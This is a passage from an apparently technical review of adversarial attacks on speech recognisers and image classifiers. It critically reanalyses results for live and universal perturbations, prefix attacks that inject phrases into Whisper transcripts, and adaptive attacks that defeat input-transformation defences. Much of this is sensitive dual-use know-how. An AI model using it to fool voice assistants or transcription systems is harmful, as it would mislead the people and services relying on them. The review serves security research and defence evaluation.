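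The last two break the causal limit and serve only as references. White noise had almost no effect. The figures below are word error rates over whole recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Without an attack, the victim's error rate on LibriSpeech is about 2%. The averages are calculated from the paper's results.

| Delay | Prefix | Semantic Gambit | Sound only | Rebuilt Camouflage | Universal | True words | Offline gradient |
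|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 s | 35.6% | 15.2% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| 0 s | 2 s | 32.7% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| 0 s | 3 s | 22.7% | 14.8% | 4.3% | 13.1% | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| 0 s | 4 s | 20.6% | 19.9% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 0 s | Average | 27.9% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 14.2% |
| 0.5 s | 1 s | 16.3% | 19.6% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
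| 0.5 s | 2 s | 20.3% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 21.2% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| 0.5 s | 4 s | 19.1% | 15.0% | 4.8% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 s | Average | 19.2% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| 1 s | 1 s | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.3% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| 1 s | 2 s | 19.0% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 13.2% |
| 1 s | 3 s | 11.3% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 12.0% |
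| 1 s | 4 s | 18.7% | 17.7% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| 1 s | Average | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.1% | 12.8% |

The best result, 35.6%, is about twice the 17.4% that the universal perturbation, the strongest live baseline, reached in the same setting. The paper presents the result as a threefold gain over the state of the art, but that figure comes from comparing it with the rebuilt Camouflage, which reached 12.2%.

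The rebuilt Camouflage is also suspiciously weak. Chiquier and colleagues' original raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate to 28.0% without training on that model. The rebuilt version trained on it but had almost no effect in some settings. The tests differ, since the original keeps perturbing until the speaker stops and predicts only half a second of perturbation at a time. Xie, Cullen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the limited information in sound alone, but their sound-only generator had the same information and did much better.

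Longer prefixes seem to weaken the attack, even though they give the attacker more to work with. This is partly because a four-second prefix requires longer test recordings, in which a three-second perturbation covers a smaller share of the words. The offline gradient attack also weakens as the prefix gets longer, although it has the full recording in every case. Xie, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the choice of test recordings and suggest that a forecast also adds less once the attacker has heard more.

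### The results at a realistic delay

At zero delay, the perturbation starts the moment the attacker stops listening. The actual pipeline took between 0.564 and 0.729 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. That is too slow for the half-second delay, so one second is the only tested delay it can meet. These times don't include the microphone and loudspeaker, for which Chiquier and colleagues allowed most of half a second.

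The delay removes most of the advantage. Semantic Gambit led the sound-only generator by an average of 12.3 points at zero delay, but by only 2.2 points at half a second and 2.8 at one second. Even this comparison favours Semantic Gambit, because the sound-only generator doesn't wait for a language model and computes its perturbation in a few milliseconds. Semantic Gambit averages 17.0% at a delay of one second, and the sound-only generator averages 15.6% at zero delay.

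A lead of two or three points may be partly luck, because each result comes from a single training run and the results vary erratically between settings. With a one-second prefix, for example, Semantic Gambit did better at a delay of one second than at half a second, although a longer delay can only make the forecast harder. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between recordings, not between training runs.

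Three alternative generator designs that also used the text averaged 16.9%, 17.6% and 18.3% at a delay of one second. These averages are close to Semantic Gambit's 17.0% and above the sound-only generator's 14.2%, so the text probably does help a little. But the design that was clearly best at zero delay had no advantage over the alternatives at delays the attack could achieve.

It is less clear that the forecast helps. At zero delay, the version given the true words averaged 17.9%, ten points below Semantic Gambit, though it should have done best if better predictions made better attacks. Xie, Cullen and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from having text even when the text doesn't match what the speaker says next.

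The transcript of the prefix may therefore be enough, but none of the comparisons tests the generator with that transcript and without a continuation. This matters because the language model accounts for about 99% of the computing time. Without it, the pipeline would take roughly 10 milliseconds, and the zero-delay results would be much closer to what an attacker could achieve.

### The offline baseline had not found the best perturbation

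Semantic Gambit beat the offline gradient attack at every prefix length when the delay was zero. Xie, Cullen and colleagues see this as evidence that language can make up for not hearing the rest of the speech. A simpler explanation is that the offline attack was weak.

An offline attack can choose any perturbation within the budget, including the one Semantic Gambit produces. If it does worse, its search stopped too early or optimized the wrong objective. A search fitted to each recording should rarely do worse than one fixed perturbation used for every recording, yet the universal perturbation beat the offline attack in three of the twelve settings and came within one point of it in five more.

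Stronger attacks on wav2vec 2.0 already existed. Chiquier and colleagues' offline attack reached 94.5% in ten steps. The attack in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) reached 100% at 30 decibels, which allows a tenth of the perturbation power allowed at 20 decibels, but it ran for 10,000 steps. Both attacks perturbed whole recordings, so their rates would be lower with a three-second window. In a nine-second recording, getting every word in the window wrong would produce a rate of about 33%, which is still far above the offline baseline's average of 14%.

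More steps might not fully fix the baseline, because it maximises the CTC loss, and a perturbation can raise that loss by making a few characters extremely improbable without making many more words wrong. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how close a live attack can come to one with access to the full audio.

### Transfer to other recognisers

Xie, Cullen and colleagues trained generators on wav2vec 2.0 and tested them on HuBERT, another recogniser pretrained on unlabelled speech, and vice versa. They also tested perturbations on Whisper-small, a 2022 model from OpenAI. The attacker still transcribed the prefix with the surrogate, and only the model that transcribed the perturbed speech changed.

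| Surrogate | Victim model | Clean word error rate | Average under attack | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | about 2% | 11.3% | 19.1% |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | about 2% | 8.4% | 12.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | about 4% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

The 19.1% again required zero delay. With a one-second delay, perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 averaged 9.1% on HuBERT, while the universal perturbation averaged 7.7%. Much of the transfer therefore doesn't depend on fitting the perturbation to the speaker.

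The researchers attribute the transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to the two models' similar design. Both process the raw sound wave, predict a character for each short stretch of sound and learn first from unlabelled speech. Whisper differs in all these respects. It starts from a map of the sound's frequencies, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, so it can use the surrounding words to override a damaged sound. It also processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, which gives it clean speech on both sides of the three-second window.

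Results on Whisper barely changed when the attack used the true words instead of the forecast, HuBERT as the surrogate, or a universal perturbation. Xie, Cullen and colleagues conclude that perturbations don't transfer from CTC models to models with a decoder.

Earlier results show that a decoder alone doesn't block transfer. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) transferred untargeted perturbations from a CTC model to a transformer with a decoder, raising its word error rate from 4.1% to 34.3%. They perturbed whole recordings, using 100 gradient steps and a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels. Whisper's larger training set (680,000 hours of speech, compared with 960 for Olivier and Raj's models) may matter more, as may the clean speech around the window.

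The evidence that wav2vec 2.0 is a better surrogate than HuBERT also needs a cautious reading. Its advantage was about seven points at zero delay but less than one point at the longer delays. Xie, Cullen and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the way wav2vec 2.0 learns from unlabelled speech. However, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj found the opposite in targeted attacks, where HuBERT was the best surrogate by a large margin.

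### Why targeted attacks rarely transfer between recognisers

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser succeeds only if the recogniser outputs the whole target sentence. If each character in a 20-character sentence had an independent 95% chance of transferring to another model, the whole sentence would transfer only 36% of the time.

In their 2020 review, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested transfer with deliberately easy targets. They used the surrogate's second- and third-ranked transcriptions of the original sentence rather than a command such as "open the door". For "Mary had a little lamb", one such target was "Mary belittled a lamb". Later papers report that this line of work found almost no targeted transfer between large recognisers, even between copies of DeepSpeech2 trained in the same way.

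Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues followed this up in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). According to Olivier and Raj, an analysis of this problem on a model for short commands identified recurrent networks and vocabulary size among the factors that limit transfer. A recurrent network carries information from each moment to the next, so a small difference between two models can grow as the sentence proceeds. A larger vocabulary increases the number of wrong outputs the victim model can produce.

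Another review, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), disagrees about the cause. It argues that how robust the perturbation is may matter more than how similar the models are, and that the earlier perturbations may have overfitted DeepSpeech. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise during optimisation and transferred from an open-source recogniser to iFlytek, a commercial one.

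Olivier, Abdullah and Raj then found a large exception. They optimised each perturbation against wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and used a third model to decide when to stop. Six unseen recognisers pretrained on similar unlabelled speech output between 50% and 81% of the target sentence's words. Two recognisers pretrained on other collections of speech output about 20%, and four with no such pretraining output at most 7.5%.

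Their explanation is that a targeted attack transfers only if the two models rely on many of the same features, and that learning from unlabelled speech leads different models to similar features. An experiment with versions of wav2vec 2.0 supports this. Pretrained versions were partly vulnerable to one another's perturbations. Versions without pretraining, when given one another's perturbations, reproduced only 19% to 23% of the target's characters, hardly more than the 15% to 20% that two unrelated sentences share by chance.

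## Universal perturbations prepared in advance

A universal perturbation needs no computation during the attack, but the same pattern has to work on photographs or speech the attacker has never seen.

### One pattern for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, first showed that such patterns exist for image classifiers. They looked for a pattern v that satisfies

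‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ p

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to a random natural photograph x, ξ is the perturbation budget and p is the share of photographs that the pattern must fool. For L∞, they set ξ to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, which became a popular choice, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021).

Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of photographs one by one, skipping any whose label the pattern already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to the pattern and brings the sum back within the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern fools the classifier on the desired share of the photographs.

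Later methods usually optimise the pattern over small batches of photographs, much as one trains a network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, give the usual objective as

maximise (1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

where f is the surrogate model, yᵢ is its label for the unaltered photograph xᵢ and n is the number of photographs.

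Averaging should make the attack weaker, because different photographs need different changes. Suppose that the gradient of the loss for one pixel is 3 in the first photograph, 2 in the second and −4 in the third. If the loss is roughly linear, perturbations fitted to each photograph raise the total loss by (3 + 2 + 4)ε = 9ε through that pixel. A universal perturbation has to move the pixel the same way in all three, so it raises the total loss by only (3 + 2 − 4)ε = ε and makes the third photograph harder to fool. In Gong and colleagues' example with two clusters, a universal perturbation fails on one cluster because the second value must go up in one and down in the other.

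### Why the patterns work anyway

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of all photographs whose label changes. (The fooling rate of Gu and colleagues counts only inputs that already fool the surrogate.) In white-box tests on six classifiers, the L∞ patterns had fooling ratios of 78% to 94%. The ratios on the training photographs were at most two points higher, so the patterns had not overfitted.

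A universal perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that about 2,000 photographs are enough for a fooling ratio of 50% or more.

Averaging weakens the attack less than the pixel example suggests because the photographs don't each need their own wrong label. On GoogLeNet, the patterns moved most photographs to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm doesn't target any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that the pattern dominates the classifier's prediction and the photograph underneath behaves somewhat like random noise.

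A network can have many different universal perturbations. Five computed for GoogLeNet from the same photographs in different orders were almost unrelated, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions.

White-box results have improved since. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on five classifiers, the average fooling ratio was 82.5% for the 2016 method, 92.9% for a method from 2020 and 95.9% for their own. However, the newest of the five classifiers, ResNet-152, dates from 2015.

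Preparing a pattern can take little computation. Zhang and colleagues use 10,000 photographs and 20 epochs. In that setting, the plain averaged objective needs one gradient per photograph per epoch, or 200,000 in total, the same number as a 20-step iterative attack on 10,000 photographs. Zhang and colleagues' own method needs about 21 times as many because it first adjusts the surrogate's weights and the photographs, in ten small steps each, to make the correct answers more certain. The pattern then has to fool the adjusted surrogate on the adjusted photographs, which is harder. Zhang and colleagues expect a pattern that works against many slightly different versions of a surrogate to transfer better to other models.

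### From one classifier to another

A pattern that fools one classifier on most photographs may still fail on most other classifiers. The table covers the L∞ patterns from 2016, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Classifier used to compute the pattern | Fooling ratio on that classifier | Average on the five others |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% |
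| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% |

On average, the fooling ratio fell from 84% to 52% when the classifier changed. The two patterns with the lowest white-box results, computed on VGG-16 and VGG-19, transferred best. These networks are very similar, which raises both averages, but each pattern still averaged at least 58% when transfer between the two was excluded.

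Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the patterns "doubly universal", meaning that they generalise across both photographs and networks. The claim is much weaker for networks than for photographs. A fooling ratio of 52% also overstates the damage somewhat, since it includes photographs that the classifier had mislabelled before the attack.

### UAPG: a generator with a learned input

UAPG, the universal attack of Xie and colleagues, reuses the trained FAPG generator but replaces the recording at its input with a vector U, which starts out random and has the same length as the recordings. For the target class t, the generator turns U into a perturbation, and UAPG clips it to the budget:

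vₜ = clip(Gₜ(U), −τ, +τ)

At each training step, UAPG picks a random target class, adds vₜ to a batch of 100 recordings and computes the same kind of loss as for FAPG. It then adjusts only U and leaves the generator unchanged. After 8,000 steps, a single U yields one universal perturbation per target class, so ten commands need only one training run. The attacker can compute all the perturbations beforehand and doesn't need the generator during the attack.

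Xie and colleagues chose this indirect route because the generator has already learned what effective perturbations look like across many recordings. They plotted perturbations for five commands, and each universal perturbation lay among the FAPG perturbations for the same command. This is weak evidence of a shared vulnerability, since the same generator produced both kinds. They didn't compare UAPG with optimising each vₜ directly under the same loss, so it isn't clear how much the generator contributes.

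In the table below, targeted success is the share of recordings the victim model assigns to the target class. Xie and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share it misclassifies in any way.

| Task | FAPG, targeted, white-box | UAPG, targeted, white-box | UAPG, fooling rate, white-box | UAPG, fooling rate, black-box | Errors without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | 97.8% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
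| Speakers | 98.4% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 80.5% | 7.2% |
| Environmental sounds | 92.9% | 86.1% | 91.0% | 69.3% | 16.6% |

With white-box access, universal perturbations lowered targeted success by seven to nine percentage points. That is a modest loss for an attack that no longer needs access to the recording, although the failure rate rose from about 2% to 10% for both commands and speakers.

UAPG's headline gain of 37 points over earlier universal attacks comes from speech commands, where it was compared with an untargeted attack. Earlier targeted attacks had already reached 86.2% on speaker recognition and 85.4% on environmental sounds. UAPG's lead on environmental sounds is 0.65 points, or about six of some 870 test recordings.

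For the black-box test, Xie and colleagues trained UAPG on a different surrogate model for each task. They describe these attacks as targeted but report only the fooling rate, which is a much easier measure to score well on than targeted success. A victim model that guessed at random among ten commands would have a fooling rate of 90% and a targeted success rate of 10%. The black-box results show that the perturbations disrupt unseen models, but not that the attacker can still choose the model's answer.

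The fooling rate also includes recordings that the victim model gets wrong without an attack. If all of those stayed wrong, UAPG fooled the unseen models on about 70% of the commands, 79% of the speakers and 63% of the environmental sounds they had recognised correctly.

Xie and colleagues compare UAPG's 73.5% on commands with the 43.5% of Gong and colleagues' live attack on the same victim model. But UAPG perturbs the whole second of sound, while the live attack's noise bursts fill only 5% of it.

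The comparison also doesn't account for timing. UAPG adds its perturbation to a cropped recording so that both start at the same instant. A live attacker doesn't know when the speaker will begin, and Xie and colleagues report no test in which the perturbation started early or late.

### A shield for the speaker's own voice

The timing problem disappears if the speaker's own device adds the perturbation before sending the sound. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, AudioShield, designed to keep eavesdroppers from transcribing calls automatically. It alters the sound from the microphone and passes it to the calling software. The speaker doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses.

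AudioShield adds its universal perturbation to a compressed version of the speech, as the codec generator does with its input-specific changes:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

E and D are the encoder and decoder of VITS, a speech-synthesis model. The change δ is the same for all speech, but its effect on the sound wave varies because the decoder combines it with what the speaker is saying.

Jin and colleagues optimised a perturbation δ on 500 recordings to make DeepSpeech2, an older speech recogniser, output a fixed sentence such as "open the door". They didn't expect this alone to work on other recognisers, so they added a second loss term that makes δ resemble the latents of a synthetic voice speaking the sentence. The term is meant to give δ features of real speech that other recognisers may also respond to. It raised the success rate by 3 to 26 percentage points on four commercial services.

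The protection counts as successful if the transcript's character error rate is at least 50%, which is stricter than requiring a single error. The table compares AudioShield with three earlier universal attacks, those of Neekhara and colleagues (2019) and Zong and colleagues (2021), and AdvDDoS (2023). The results are averages over ten target sentences, calculated from the published figures, except for Neekhara's attack, which has no target sentence. NISQA is an automatic rating of sound quality from 1 to 5, and unaltered speech scored 3.99.

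| Attack | Google | Amazon | iFlytek | Alibaba | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara | 31.1% | 32.3% | 74.6% | 58.2% | 1.71 |
| Zong | 62.4% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 58.3% | 1.14 |
| AdvDDoS | 36.8% | 24.6% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 1.48 |
| AudioShield | 85.2% | 84.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 2.28 |

AudioShield led on three of the four services. Jin and colleagues' main results average 82.4% across the services, compared with 77.8% over ten sentences, because the main results use only "open the door". They chose this sentence partly because it did well on these same services. A speaker who doesn't know the eavesdropper's recogniser couldn't make that choice, so the ten-sentence average is a better estimate.

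The success rates exclude recordings for which a service returned no transcript. On Google, this excluded an average of 1,480 of 2,000 recordings for Zong's attack and 469 for AudioShield. An empty transcript also protects the speaker, and if it counts as a success, Zong's rate on Google rises to about 90%, slightly above AudioShield's 89%. AudioShield's average lead over Zong on the four services then shrinks from 21 points to about five, so its clearest advantage is its sound quality.

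AudioShield's audio quality is still well below that of normal speech. With "open the door", 49 listeners gave it an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for the other attacks. The perturbation causes most of the loss in quality, since VITS without one scored 3.84 on NISQA in Jin and colleagues' comparison of candidate models. Increasing the limit on δ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the NISQA score from 2.45 to 1.72.

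Jin and colleagues also asked the listeners to transcribe what they heard, but they don't report how accurate the transcripts were. This is a serious omission, because a system that garbles speech for people as well as machines would score well on every measure of protection.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues concluded that perturbations from models trained with the CTC loss don't transfer to models with a decoder. AudioShield's perturbation came from such a CTC model, but it raised the word error rate of Whisper-large-v3, which has a decoder, to 96.8%, while Semantic Gambit barely affected Whisper-small. The difference may come from the strength of the attack, because AudioShield alters all of the speech and degrades it audibly. Part of it could also come from VITS, because Jin and colleagues don't report how well the recognisers transcribe speech passed through VITS without a perturbation. VITS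 can't explain the whole effect, since the success rate on Google rose as Jin and colleagues allowed larger changes to the latents.

AudioShield also loses much of the speed of a universal perturbation. It doesn't have to compute δ during a call, but it must run the encoder and decoder on everything the speaker says. In a live test with ten recordings, the delay was 409 milliseconds, compared with about 6 milliseconds for the three attacks that add a pattern directly to the sound. Even an input-specific perturbation from FAPG took only 50 milliseconds in Xie and colleagues' tests, although on different hardware. Jin and colleagues consider 409 milliseconds acceptable for a conversation.

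### GhostPrefix: sound played before the speech

An attacker who can't alter the speaker's voice can use a perturbation that doesn't need precise timing. AdvPulse, a 2020 attack on speaker and command recognition, used a short universal perturbation that could overlap the speech at any moment. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) avoids the overlap. Its universal perturbation is a sound lasting half a second to three seconds that comes before the speech, so it doesn't have to line up with any particular word.

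A sound that ends before the speech begins can affect the transcript if the recogniser has a decoder, as Whisper does. The sound strongly influences the decoder's first tokens, and each later token depends on those before it. If the decoder produces the end-of-transcript token, it stops without transcribing the speech that follows.

Models trained with the CTC loss have less of this weakness because they predict the characters for each short stretch of sound independently. A prefix can insert words at the start of their transcripts but has little effect on what comes later.

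Liu and colleagues tested attacks with three goals on 13 open models: adding a chosen phrase to the start of an otherwise correct transcript, replacing the whole transcript, and making it as wrong as possible. For CTC models, they report results only for the first goal. The averages below are calculated from their results on recordings they hadn't used for training.

| Model family | Models | Phrase added | Word error rate after the phrase | Transcript replaced | Word error rate, untargeted |
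|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) | 3 | 96.9% | 2.9% | – | – |
| Omnilingual (CTC) | 2 | 99.7% | 3.1% | – | – |
| Omnilingual (decoder) | 2 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 91.6% | 166% |
| Whisper (decoder) | 6 | 96.4% | 15.1% | 95.4% | 101% |

The untargeted results differ more than expected, given the families' similar designs. An empty transcript has a word error rate of exactly 100%, so Whisper may often have produced little or nothing, while the Omnilingual models must have added many words that nobody spoke.

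These are high rates for a universal attack, particularly because replacing a transcript counts as a success only if every word matches. Semantic Gambit's universal baseline, which played over the speech, never raised the word error rate above 18.5%. The two attacks are only loosely comparable because GhostPrefix doesn't have to be masked by speech. People can hear it, and Liu and colleagues designed the version for real rooms to resemble everyday sounds. Listeners rated its naturalness at 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real recordings of such sounds.

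The attacker also needs to know roughly when to play the prefix, though not the exact moment a word starts. In the digital tests, the prefix was always the first sound the recogniser received. In tests with live speakers, Liu and colleagues played it when someone began to speak or during natural pauses.

Although the prefixes are called universal, each one works for a single model and a single goal, so the digital tests needed 29 of them, and a different phrase would need a new one. Training took up to 75 passes through the training recordings on one GPU, but Liu and colleagues don't report the time this required. UAPG, by contrast, covers all its target classes in one training run, although its victim models choose from a short list of answers.

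The results on 13 models also don't show transfer, because Liu and colleagues trained every prefix with white-box access to the model they tested it on. They leave black-box transfer to future work. In one demonstration, they played a prefix near a voice assistant that used Whisper, while Zoom's transcription service listened to the same room. The assistant's transcript included the injected phrase, but Zoom's contained only the user's real question. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the prefix doesn't sound like a spoken command, but in this case the attack also failed to transfer to another recogniser.

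## Whether fast perturbations survive defences

Most of the success rates so far were measured on victim models that received the perturbed input unchanged. A model's owner can defend it by cleaning each input first or by training the model to resist perturbations. An iterative attack can account for such a defence while computing the perturbation, but a one-pass generator can only use what it learned in training.

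### Four families of defence

Input transformations alter an image before classification to try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the object recognisable. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. Pixel deflection, introduced in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then removes noise from the image. It uses an activation map like CAG's to select mostly background pixels for replacement.

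Randomisation changes the input unpredictably, for example by resizing an image to a random size and padding it with zeros, so the attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive.

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. It chooses the model's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where δ stays within the perturbation budget. In practice, an iterative attack finds a harmful δ for each training image, and the model learns to classify the result correctly.

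Purification uses a generative model, trained on natural images, to replace the input with a similar but more natural image. DiffPure adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) reports that DiffPure took 26 and 289 seconds per batch in two experiments, while another purifier, NRP, took 0.12 and 1.8 seconds. Defences must also keep up with live input, so a camera system could hardly use DiffPure at those speeds.

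### Ignoring a defence or adapting to it

If a defence applies a transformation g to the input x before the classifier f, the defended model computes f(g(x)). An attack that ignores the defence follows the gradient of f alone, while an adaptive attack follows the gradient of f(g(x)). The adaptive attack is difficult if g has no useful gradient or behaves randomly.

Suppose a defence rounds colour values between 0 and 1 to eight levels, 1/7 apart. A pixel of 0.48 becomes 3/7, or 0.429. Raising it to 0.49 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. But raising it by 16/255, to 0.543, changes the rounded value to 4/7, or 0.571. The defence has enlarged a change of 0.063 to 0.143, and an attacker only needs to know whether to raise or lower the pixel value to exploit this.

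Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, obtained that direction with a method called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Since g(x) is close to x, the simplest approximation is to pretend that g changes nothing:

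∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

For random defences, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several random draws of the defence at every step.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding useful gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. For some of these defences, the table compares the accuracy their developers reported with the accuracy under an adaptive attack.

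| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations, ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Only adversarial training held up as its developers had claimed. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini then attacked two more defences, pixel deflection and the guided denoiser (a network trained to remove perturbations). They reduced the accuracy of both to 0% with an L∞ budget of only 4/255.

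Adapting an attack to a defence takes more computation. BPDA often needs more steps because its gradients are inexact, and EOT needs several gradients per step (ten against one of the random defences). The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reply that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. But a ten-second delay would stop an attack on live speech.

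### CAG's defence test

Phan and colleagues tested CAG on ImageNet against pixel deflection, random resizing and padding, reduction to 3 bits per colour value, and JPEG compression at quality 75. They used 10,000 images that all three of CAG's training classifiers classified correctly. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The iterative attack in the table is the iterative fast gradient sign method.

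| Defence | CAG, white-box | Iterative, white-box | CAG, black-box | Iterative, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 42.2% |
| Pixel deflection | 27.6% | 14.8% | 33.6% | 57.3% |
| Randomisation | 4.3% | 22.2% | 6.1% | 43.9% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7.5% | 10.2% | 13.0% | 50.1% |
| JPEG compression | 8.2% | 12.6% | 13.5% | 49.4% |

CAG left lower accuracy in every row but one. However, the black-box columns reflect both transfer and robustness, because the iterative attack failed on 42.2% of the images even without a defence. We can separate the two by dividing the error rate under each defence by the error rate without one.

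| Defence | CAG, white-box | Iterative, white-box | CAG, black-box | Iterative, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection | 73% | 89% | 68% | 74% |
| Randomisation | 97% | 82% | 96% | 97% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 93% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| JPEG compression | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |

By this measure, the two attacks are about equally robust to bit-depth reduction and JPEG. CAG is clearly more robust only to randomisation in the white-box test, and clearly less robust to pixel deflection. Its large lead in the black-box columns comes almost entirely from better transfer.

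Phan and colleagues added activation maps to CAG with defences such as pixel deflection in mind, yet pixel deflection weakened CAG more than any other defence did. This may be weak evidence about the maps, though, because the test replaced only 100 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels (0.2%), and the noise removal that followed probably caused most of the effect. There is no run without the maps for comparison.

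The figures also omit each defence's error rate on unaltered images, so the defence itself may have caused some of the remaining errors. CAG is a targeted attack, but the table shows only whether the classifier gave the correct label. An image of a cat perturbed to be classified as a truck therefore counts in CAG's favour even if the defended classifier labels it a boat.

Phan and colleagues called these four defences state-of-the-art in 2020, but adaptive attacks had broken them all in 2018. In their "white-box" test, both attacks had access to the classifier but ignored the defence. An iterative attack using EOT would have had a good chance of cutting the 22.2% under randomisation to nearly zero, as it did for Athalye and colleagues.

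The test is still a fair measure of whether perturbations survive unplanned processing when the attacker doesn't know the defence, and CAG's mostly did. Athalye and Carlini consider an attacker extremely weak if they ignore possible defences, because any serious attacker would allow for them. The test therefore shows that CAG's perturbations aren't fragile, but not that they can defeat a strong defence.

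### Generators against robustly trained models

The best recent comparison of generators with iterative attacks on robust models comes from Liu and colleagues, who developed the generator that gets its targets from Stable Diffusion. All attacks were targeted, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows average success rates separately for two adversarially trained Inception models and four ResNet-50 models trained on stylised, augmented or additional images. SU was the best iterative attack on average. CGNC is another generator for many classes.

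| Surrogate | Attack | Adversarially trained | Other robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | SU, iterative | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Inception-v3 | C-GSP, generator | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| Inception-v3 | CGNC, generator | 23.4% | 31.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Liu and colleagues, generator | 37.3% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-152 | SU, iterative | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-152 | C-GSP, generator | 15.3% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-152 | CGNC, generator | 24.4% | 64.3% |
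| ResNet-152 | Liu and colleagues, generator | 30.2% | 69.9% |

The generators did far better than SU, but SU was already weak without a defence. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SU's success rate averaged 12.8% on six ordinary classifiers, compared with 64.3% for Liu and colleagues' generator. On the adversarially trained models, SU's rate fell to about an eighth of its original value and the generator's to almost half. This suggests the generator has some real advantage in robustness, although ratios of such small numbers aren't reliable.

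Some iterative attacks were better than SU. Those in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* roughly matched C-GSP, which scored many times higher than SU here. The iterative results on ordinary classifiers match those in *Dual-Flow* almost to the last decimal, so the two papers probably reused the same figures and are not independent evidence.

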